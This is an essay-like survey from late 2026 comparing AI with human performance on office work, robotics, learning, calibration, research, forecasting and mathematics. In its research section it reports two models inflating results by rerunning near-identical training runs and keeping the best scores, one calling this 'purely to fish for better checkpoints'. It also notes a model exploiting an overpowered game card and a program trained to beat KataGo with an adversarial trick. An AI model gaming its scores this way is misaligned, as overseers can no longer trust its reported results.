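The zero is partly a result of how the tasks were chosen, as were the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The average score is a better sign of progress here, and the number of removed tasks would be an even better one.

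### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has measured how often its AI agents complete the work that its researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

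Success varied a lot with the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI has more experience with coding agents than almost any other employer, so unfamiliarity with the tools is unlikely to explain the failures.

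The rise in the success rate since March is harder to interpret than the differences between tasks, because researchers chose what to delegate and the mix of tasks changed over those months. If they learned to give agents the jobs that agents are good at, the success rate would have risen even with the same models. The rise could also understate progress if researchers began delegating harder work.

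In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with the success rates, because an intern who gets stuck can ask for help. The Rundown AI notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September figures needed a person to step in. Those figures also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

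Agents that fail at more than half of their tasks can still be worth using if the failures are easy to spot. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Work | What counts as success | Best or overall result |
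|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study | 12,078 written assignments, half of them under 2.75 hours | Usable without changes, in an experienced worker's opinion | 60% across 41 models from 2023–2025 |
| GDPval | 1,320 office tasks, seven hours on average | At least as good as a professional's work | About 74% in 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, at least 25 hours on average | At least as good as the work a client paid for | 41.3% in November 2026 |
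| Epoch AI | Its own staff's tasks (11 in October) | Every requirement for an employee met | No tasks in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Tasks its researchers gave to agents | Completed without human help | 46% on 2–4 hour tasks in October 2026 |

In the MIT ratings, the pass rate depended heavily on the standard. The same answers passed 60% of the time when they only had to be "just good enough", but only 27% of the time when they had to be better than an average worker's. A shop owner can accept the lower standard for a routine letter to a supplier, but probably won't when paying for a new logo.

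In autumn 2025, the best AI scores were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The kind of work explains this gap better than a higher standard or longer tasks. Models are trained on a huge number of reports and can write one directly, but to make an animation with sound, they have to operate several programs and judge how the result looks and sounds. The standard is similar, since both tests measure how often the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Length also explains little of the gap. On the MIT curve, success falls by less than four points between a seven-hour task and a 25-hour one, and on the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder.

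Task length matters more at OpenAI, where success in October was 11 points lower on tasks twice as long. The MIT curve would predict a drop of about two points. The OpenAI result is closer to METR's, probably because most of the work at OpenAI, like METR's tasks, is programming in which later steps depend on earlier ones. A time horizon may therefore be a sensible way to describe AI's progress in software but a poor one for office work in general.

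Missing context also lowers scores. The MIT assignments contained everything the model needed, while Epoch AI's models had to gather context for themselves, as an employee would. Mertens cites the context supplied in the MIT assignments as a reason not to treat their success rates as the share of tasks that companies could automate today. Murray adds in *How will AI automation hit* that the information in a real workplace may be incomplete, hard to bring together or subject to regulation. None of these studies gave the same tasks to the same models both with and without the full context, so they don't show how much missing context lowers scores.

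### How fast the gap is narrowing

All five studies found improvement, although they used different judges and different kinds of work. The rates of improvement varied widely. The MIT study found a gain of 8 to 10 points a year, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 39 points in just over a year.

One reason is that the newest models in the MIT study date from August 2025, while most of the rise on the Remote Labor Index came in 2026. If progress on written tasks has also sped up, the forecast that Mertens and colleagues call an upper bound may be too low.

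A strict standard can also turn steady progress into a sudden rise. Suppose a project has ten parts, the client rejects it if any part is bad, and the model does each part well with the same probability, independently of the others. A model that gets 69% of the parts right will complete 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 2.4% of the projects, and one that gets 91.5% right will complete 41%. People who do the separate parts would see gradual improvement, while a freelancer who sells whole projects would see a sudden jump. By the same reasoning, Epoch AI could go from having none of its tasks automated to having several automated within a few model releases, although the remaining requirements may be the hardest to meet.

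It is harder to say how much of the gap is left, because none of these figures comes with a score for another person doing the same work. On the Remote Labor Index, judges compare a model's work with the original freelancer's. Another freelancer of equal skill would also score below 100%, because the judges would sometimes prefer the original. If that freelancer scored 60%, a model at 41.3% would be closer to parity than it seems. In the MIT study, the judges rated no answers written by people, and an average worker's answers might also fall short of a 7 quite often.

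Success rates also leave out the cost of finding and fixing failures. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 for each of Fable 5's attempts. With 15.8% of attempts succeeding, each acceptable project could cost up to $950, compared with the $600 a freelancer charged on average. At a success rate of 41.3%, that maximum would fall to about $360, but the client would still have to check all the work to find the acceptable projects, then hire a freelancer for the rest.

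A job is also more than a collection of separate tasks. A bookkeeper who sorts receipts also knows which supplier always sends the wrong invoice and notices when the shop is running out of money. Nobody assigns these things, so they would not appear in a set of test tasks, and an AI system could pass every test in the table without being able to do them.

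## Where AI still falls short of people

An AI system's failure at a freelance project seldom shows which ability the system lacked. Working mostly from results of 2023 to 2025, Margondai and colleagues identify five areas in which people kept a clear advantage: staying reliable over long stretches of work, handling problems unlike any seen before, knowing when they are wrong, learning from little experience, and acting physically.

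AI no longer falls short of people on new problems, at least when they have a definite answer. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra needed 64.1% fewer moves than the human baseline, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Each would typically take a world expert up to about a day, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% correctly at an average cost of under $3 a problem, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*.

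The other gaps remain, as does the gap in judgement in open-ended research, where nobody supplies a question with one right answer. Each gap may be due to a different kind of barrier from those AI has already overcome, one that more of the usual training would not remove, or developers may have started late and put little training into the ability. Past progress seldom shows which explanation is right. *Underdetermination at the frontier* points out that if AI has not yet hit a ceiling, there may be no ceiling or AI may not have reached it. Better evidence comes from what happens when developers try hard to close a gap, and from whether the gains extend to cases they did not train for.

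### Physical work in ordinary homes

Robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* attributes the figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities, on which the best team completed 12.4% of tasks in full. Margondai and colleagues assume a human score of 100%, because people do such chores routinely.

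BEHAVIOR-1K takes place in simulated homes, although the AI Index calls its chores real household tasks. RLBench, a test of handling objects on which the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time, is also simulated. The messiness of the physical world therefore can't explain the difference between the two scores, but the length of the chores may explain much of it. A robot that got each step right 89.4% of the time would complete a 19-step chore only about 12% of the time.

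*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed what real robots could do in February 2026. Of six household tasks, folding laundry and tidying a bedroom came closest to working. Robots from Physical Intelligence succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans, and one of the company's models could fold 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. But no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and no company had shown a robot lifting a bag out of an indoor bin or tying it shut. Robots typically took two to ten times as long as a person, though this matters little if the person is out while the robot works.

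These results date from the start of the year, so robots may have improved since. There is no earlier series of comparable tests from which to calculate a rate of progress.

A late start explains a good part of the gap in robotics. Physical Intelligence trained one model on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it did nearly as well as a model trained on the test homes. For most of a set of harder tasks, including unlocking a door with a key, the company collected less than nine hours of practice data per task, a tiny amount compared with the text a language model learns from. Its robots succeeded at these harder tasks about 52% of the time on average.

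Hardware may be a separate barrier. The person who set the key task called it extremely hard for a robot with no sense of force. Picking up a glass also requires more precision than crossing a room, where a robot can be off by ten centimetres.

To tell these explanations apart, a developer could train three versions of the same robot on data from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 homes, then test each in unfamiliar homes under awkward conditions, such as a nearly full dishwasher or plates with dried food on them. If the success rate kept rising with more data, the robots had mainly lacked data. If it levelled off far below the human rate and rose again only with better hands or sensors, the hardware had been limiting them.

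### Learning on the job

Khoja and Hiscott thought continual learning was the one ability that would need a breakthrough. *Continual Learning*, an essay from the same period, distinguished it from memory. A household robot with a memory has a record of which plants it watered last week, while one that learns also gets better at watering them. The essay argued that AI had made no measurable progress at continual learning, so nobody could forecast when it would succeed.

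Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models improve with practice by having them play a board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly while taking notes. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that models are unlikely to have memorized the game because it is obscure, and that it requires little spatial reasoning because it consists mostly of cards. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little evidence of learning. Scores did not improve over 30 playthroughs and were far below those of expert players.

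In October, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, but only by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, have since improved substantially over ten playthroughs, which is what the benchmark was meant to test. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou puts their improvement close to that of people. So a very wide gap between AI and people in learning this game nearly closed in about five months.

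An experiment from the summer suggests that earlier AI systems lacked people's ability to make lasting improvements through practice. *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026) describes how Yingying Guo and colleagues had 32 students play 709 matches of three competitive games. At first the students mostly chose whichever move gained the most at once, but with practice they began to look further ahead. On the measure used for each game, 11 of 12 players improved in the first, 10 of 11 in the second and 8 of 9 in the third. Four kinds of AI agent designed to learn from experience made only brief gains. They reflected on their play but could not turn those reflections into a lasting change in how they played.

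Notes written by one model can also help another. In Agno's *ARC AGI Arcade*, GPT-5.6 wrote manuals for a set of games, and the manuals raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 37 to 96. The manuals might have contained solutions to copy, but Agno points out that Gemini still got stuck on the game with the most documentation. Agno sells software, so independent confirmation would be useful.

All this concerns learning that fits into notes, but a new shop assistant also picks up things that are hard to write down, such as which customers like to be left alone. Playing a game with fixed rules ten times is also a much easier test than working for six months in a job whose rules change. People still learn from far less material than language models do. According to Margondai and colleagues, children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, and language models train on 1,000 to 10,000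 times as many.

The EBR-bench result is good evidence against a barrier to learning from notes, because several models got past the apparent barrier within months. It provides little evidence about skills that notes can't capture. A better test would put an AI system and a new employee in the same unfamiliar job for three months and track their progress. If the system stopped improving once its notes became too long to read in one go, while the employee kept improving, that would suggest the system needs a way to update its weights as it works.

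### Knowing when one is wrong

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. A shop owner could let such a system file the receipts it was sure about and check only the rest. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = √( Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) (*c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)² )

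Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i*, *N* is the total number of answers, *c*ᵢ is the group's average confidence and *a*ᵢ is the share of its answers that are right. A perfectly calibrated system has an error of zero.

Published figures show that models judge their own accuracy poorly, but the figures are old. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models said they were 80–100% sure whether or not they were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the first models tested had calibration errors above 70 points. Human experts are far from perfect at this too, but they usually know where their competence ends.

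The exam favoured questions that models got wrong, which exaggerated their overconfidence. The measured error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can also shrink just because the model gets more questions right. A model that always says it is 90% sure has an error of 82 points if it gets 8% of the questions right, and 16 points if it gets 74% right. The rise in scores since 2025 has therefore probably reduced the error, but that would not show that models have become better at telling their good answers from their bad ones.

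More recent evidence is indirect. When Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's work in November 2026, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A system with that bias will not reliably catch its mistakes by checking its own work.

One theoretical argument for a barrier is a proof, cited by Margondai and colleagues, that a language model whose predictions are statistically calibrated must make up rare facts at some minimum rate. If a person's birthday appears only once in the training data, for example, the model may have little basis for telling the true date from other plausible ones. But a system can avoid giving a false birthday by declining to answer, so the proof does not show that AI must be unaware of what it doesn't know.

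The way developers train and test models is a simpler explanation. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank, so a model never loses by guessing. If a wrong answer cost *k* points, a model with probability *p* of being right should answer only when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a model gains one point for a right answer, loses three for a wrong one and gets zero for declining to answer, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A developer could train a model under this rule on law and science questions, then test how well it estimates its own accuracy at sorting receipts. Good calibration on the receipts would suggest that models had lagged behind people in judging their own accuracy because training gave them the wrong incentives. If the model had learned only when to decline law and science questions, it would still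 lack general self-knowledge. Anthropic's models already came close to the human rate of made-up answers on SimpleQA in 2025, which supports the incentive explanation.

### Staying coherent over weeks

Shopkeepers make mistakes, but they usually notice and go on running the shop. Vending-Bench, a 2025 test, had AI models run a deliberately simple simulated business for a long time. Margondai and colleagues report that every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failures and never recovered. The failures were not clearly linked to the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone might not have prevented them.

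Recovering from mistakes matters more than avoiding every one. An agent that has a 5% chance of going wrong each day and can't recover has only a 36% chance of still being on track after 20 working days (0.95²⁰). If it went wrong just as often but always noticed and recovered the next day, it would be on track about 95% of the time.

People used to overtake AI within a few days of work on a task. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. AI has improved a lot since then, as METR's time horizons show for software. It has also improved quickly at *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which early choices limit later ones. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models could barely win a few months earlier and now win more than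 90% of games at the easiest setting, but at most 20% at the hardest.

Games and 30-hour programming tasks don't show how AI would do on work lasting several weeks. 凤凰网 reports that one test of GPT-6.2 Astra ran for seven days without progress. Theo Browne, one of the model's early testers, had already spent more than $300,000 getting models to rewrite TypeScript, a widely used programming language, in another language, Rust. This is a single report about a very demanding project, and an ordinary programmer would not have got far in seven days either.

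AI could lag on long tasks because they take too long to practise often, not because of any special barrier. An agent can attempt a ten-minute task thousands of times during training, but a month-long task gives one result per copy of the model per month. Coherence also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. A second agent could compare the work with the original plan every evening, and when a computer can check each step, as in a formal proof, it can catch an error before later steps rely on it.

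If good records and regular checks stopped AI agents from derailing on long runs, the main problem would have been poor supporting software. A barrier in the models themselves would be more likely if agents still got stuck with that support, and if each new generation derailed as often per day as the last while its other scores rose. Developers would need to test this on messy work such as running a business, because agents working on software and proofs get unusually clear signs that they have made a mistake.

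### Inventing a research method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which Epoch AI examined whether models could carry out a whole research project, from idea to finished result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip and no internet access. They had to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

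On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for the extra time, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved about 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If such runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this made their scores misleading, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Better calibration would therefore not have fixed the problem.

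Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and still didn't match its results. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method and gave up after several experiments went badly. The models therefore had trouble making the idea work as well as finding it.

The comparison uses an unusually strong human result, because SDPO is a published success. Epoch AI does not give a score for other researchers set the same task, and plenty of capable people with 3,000 hours of computing would also have failed to invent anything as good. The 15% figure therefore compares AI with a successful research team rather than a typical researcher.

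MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, asked researchers to grade AI agents' attempts at questions from the researchers' own papers. The researchers rejected the attempts. In another test, Prime Intellect gave agents a program for training a small language model and told them that a better method existed. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, while the best human entry has cut the number of training steps from about 3,290 to 2,600.

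AI has made some progress at invention. In a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 made real changes to a better program, which the other two could not improve. Speed is easy to measure, so this result is evidence of progress at inventing ways to reach a fixed goal, and weaker evidence about choosing goals.

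### Judging which research is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final set contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

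The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' verdict on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model got about 37% of the way from guessing to the human level. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, newer models did no better than chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the fall in November may be partly due to chance. But the newer models are much better at mathematics and programming, and if their judgement had improved as much, even this small test should have shown it.

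The human figure overstates how well people do, because Baig and colleagues kept the pairs on which researchers were most likely to agree. Before any discussion or filtering, agreement was only 53%. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimates that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and adds that Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and could not search the web. The researchers and Fable 5 might both do better with more time. Agreement with researchers also doesn't show who was right, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

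Neglect explains AI's poor research judgement less convincingly than it explains clumsy robots, because leading AI companies are trying hard to build automated researchers. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that we don't yet know how to train for research taste or the ability to come up with ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted, and very good at producing output that AI graders rate highly. If that is right, more training against AI graders could make a model's judgement worse.

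But a shortage of examples labelled as good or bad could produce the same pattern. Whether a research idea was good may become clear only after months of work, so developers have few outcomes to train on. They could collect thousands of finished projects, including unpublished failures, and train a model to predict which ones had succeeded. If the model also made better predictions in a field left out of its training, that would suggest that research taste is a skill models can learn with enough data. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* leaves open how quickly targeted training and better software around the models could overcome the lack of creativity and judgement, and describes plans to repeat its tests regularly to find out. For now, the case for a real barrier is stronger here than for the other gaps because developers have put in a lot of effort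 with little visible gain.

### The gaps in December 2026

The last column gives the confidence that people are still ahead.

| Gap | Latest figures | Trend | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work in ordinary homes | Best team completed 12.4% of simulated chores; real robots folded 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items | Laundry and tidying work in some unfamiliar homes; no comparable series | High |
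| Learning a game from practice | Best models improve almost as much as people over ten playthroughs | From no improvement in July 2026 | Low |
| Learning a job over months | No direct comparison | Unknown; better note-taking should help | Moderate |
| Knowing when one is wrong | Calibration errors above 70 points in early 2025; models still preferred their own work to better human work in November 2026 | Unknown, because rising scores reduce the error by themselves | Moderate |
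| Staying coherent over weeks | No broad measurement; one seven-day run without progress | Fast for tasks of up to a day or two, unclear beyond that | Moderate |
| Inventing a training method | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain | Newer models did better, but had probably seen the method | High for successful research teams, low for typical researchers |
| Judging research proposals | Best model 60%, researchers an estimated 77% | No gain in the November rerun | Moderate, because the test is small |

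## Whether closing the gaps would make AI better at everything

AI has closed some of its gaps with people very quickly, and the average gap across many tasks may soon be close to zero. Even then, AI could be worse than people at some of those tasks, and it would not necessarily be better at any of them.

### The average gap and the worst gap

Suppose researchers score an AI system on ten abilities, using a scale on which people score 100 for each. The system starts at 60 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth, so its average gap is

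(9 × 40 + 90) / 10 = 45 points.

A few years later, it scores 105 on the nine abilities and still 10 on the tenth. The average gap is now

(9 × (−5) + 90) / 10 = 4.5 points.

A chart of the average would show that the gap had shrunk by nine-tenths, but the worst gap would still be 90 points. If the nine scores rose to 110, the average gap would be zero. At 120, the average gap would be −9. The system would then be ahead of people on average but still almost useless at one task in ten.

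An average gap of 4.5 points could also come from a system that scored 95.5 on all ten abilities, slightly worse than people on each. So we can't tell from the average whether AI is ahead on nine abilities or on none.

Someone who expects AI to surpass people at everything could drop the average and argue that each gap is closing separately. This is a much better argument, but it needs a trend for every ability, and some trends are missing or flat. For example, GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 at storing long-term memories. But a flat trend doesn't prove that a gap is permanent. Within about five months, models went from learning nothing from practice at a board game to learning almost as well as people.

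AI cannot be better than people at literally everything. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so an AI system can at best draw against one. A more sensible claim is that AI will be at least as good as people at every task and better wherever there is room for improvement. That still requires every gap to be zero or less.

### What happened after AI reached human level

Progress might also stop once AI matches people, particularly where it learns by imitating them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) offers one way to check. It estimates how long programs took to go from beginner level to surpassing the best player, and how long they kept improving afterwards. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) do the same for Go and for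 recognising what is in a photograph.

| Task | Time to reach a beginner's level | Time to cross the human range | Further improvement up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years | About 11 years |
| Go | 0–19 years | More than 30 years | 3 years |
| Recognising photographs | More than 14 years | 3 years | 5 years |

For photographs, the human range runs from an untrained person to a trained one. The system gets five guesses at each picture's category and counts as right if any guess is correct.

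Progress continued past the human level in all three. The last column ends in 2020 only because AI Impacts did its research then, so it doesn't show how long improvement can continue. The time needed to cross the human range varied too much to help predict how long another task will take.

The human range in chess is very wide. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, a beginner is rated about 800 and the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. A player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent over many games, and the human range contains more than five such gaps. AI Impacts adds that chess programs have probably raised the human record, because top players learn from them.

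These three tasks are not typical. Each has a clear score, and a program can practise chess or Go against itself without any human examples. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to collect crossing times for more skills but ended up concentrating on the strengths and errors of programs, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts. Such tests don't show when a program passed the average person.

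### Forecasting: level with professionals

AI has only recently caught up with the best human forecasters, and it is not clear that it has gone past them. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI bots with a team of ten professionals on questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. It combines the forecasts of ten leading bots into one, does the same for the professionals, and scores the two against each other. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores for six seasons:

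| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. If the professionals gave a yes-or-no event an 80% chance, the bots gave it 65%, and it happened, the bots' deficit would be roughly 20 points. With a deficit of 0.26 points, the bots would have given it a 79.8% chance.

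The trend in the first four scores would not have predicted the last two. The bots seemed to be falling further behind until mid-2025, although the scores were uncertain enough that their ability may not have changed at all. Then most of the gap disappeared between one tournament and the next.

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), but this does not prove that the two teams are equally good. In spring, the 95% interval ran from a bot deficit of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so either team might have been slightly better.

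The near-tie also hides differences between questions. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots were ahead by 3.47 points on questions that asked for a number and behind by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, though there were only 21 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones. The comparison also depends on which bots are in the team. In summer, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that season, compared with nine in spring.

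Results from other contests are similar, though some are more favourable to AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. According to the news agency AFP, AI systems went on to take the top two places in the cup.

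In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew its conclusion from a separate benchmark. On some of the benchmark's questions, forecasters can see the price in a prediction market, which pools the judgement of many traders. *The copier line* finds that of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than the price they saw and none demonstrably did better. So AI may have matched the best individual forecasters without clearly surpassing people's combined judgement.

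Even the best possible forecaster may not do much better than today's best, because some events are close to unpredictable. If so, scores will bunch together near the limit of what can be predicted, and AI could stay roughly level with professionals even if it has no weakness that they don't share.

### Mathematics: problems that people had failed to solve

AI has gone clearly beyond what people had achieved together in mathematics. The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid gives about

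*n*^(1 + *C* / log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so this is only slightly faster than linear growth. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements have at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ could be 0.014. Although this is small, it does not shrink as *n* grows, so for large enough *n* the new arrangements have more pairs than the grid by any given factor. The full problem remains open, because nobody has proved an upper limit much better than the *n*^(4/3) limit from 1984.

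A system can solve one problem that nobody had been able to solve without being better at mathematics in general. Up to the summer, AI's greatest mathematical successes had been with Erdős's problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Those problems may suit AI unusually well.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons why an AI model found the disproof when mathematicians had not. Thomas Bloom writes that, to find the construction, a mathematician would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, think it worth extending the grid to more exotic number systems, and know enough of the relevant theory to make that work. Few people would have met all four conditions. The model met them because it could work at length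 and draw on knowledge of many fields. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

Timothy Gowers, one of Bloom's co-authors, misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. A computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

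To make this distinction more precise, Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes *k* bits to write down, and the expert then needs time *t* to finish the proof, the difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*.

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possible sets. The hint "Look for a counterexample" takes about one bit, or somewhat more if it is surprising. Gowers guesses that the unit distance disproof needed only a short set of hints. If so, AI might have an advantage on problems of this kind, while people could still be better at finding proofs that need a long chain of surprising ideas. Gowers saw little reason to expect people to still be better at this two years later.

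The evidence changed in about six months. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns a function closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859.

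Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

AI's part in proving the Riemann Hypothesis is strong evidence against the idea that AI solves only problems that happen to suit it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters expected a solution in 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the methods should extend to anything you "can definitely test", including making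 AI better at making AI. But this leaves out tasks without a definite test, where AI's progress is most in doubt.

The Riemann proof also does not compare AI alone with people, since Alpöge worked with Claude for months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). OpenAI's model, by contrast, produced most of its October results from a single prompt. In Gowers's terms, Alpöge may have supplied some of the hints. A mathematician working with AI did what no mathematician had managed without it, but it is hard to say how many hints Claude would have needed.

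Even within mathematics, AI's abilities remain uneven. Alpöge's attempts to write the proof out for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Michael Rubinstein is writing a guide with the help of three companies' AI systems. The draft he posted two days after the announcement (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) is 265 pages long and still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove. These attempts show that an AI system can help find a proof long before anybody, human or AI, can explain it well. They are not a fair test of AI's skill at explaining, because any proof this long would be hard to explain.

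### Weak spots in superhuman Go programs

A system can also be far better than people at a task and still have a weakness that a person can exploit. The program KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained another program to beat it.

The adversary wins through a trick rather than by playing Go well in the ordinary sense. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to stop the adversary from capturing the whole ring. The trick worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions before each move, so more computing did not remove the weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use the trick without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

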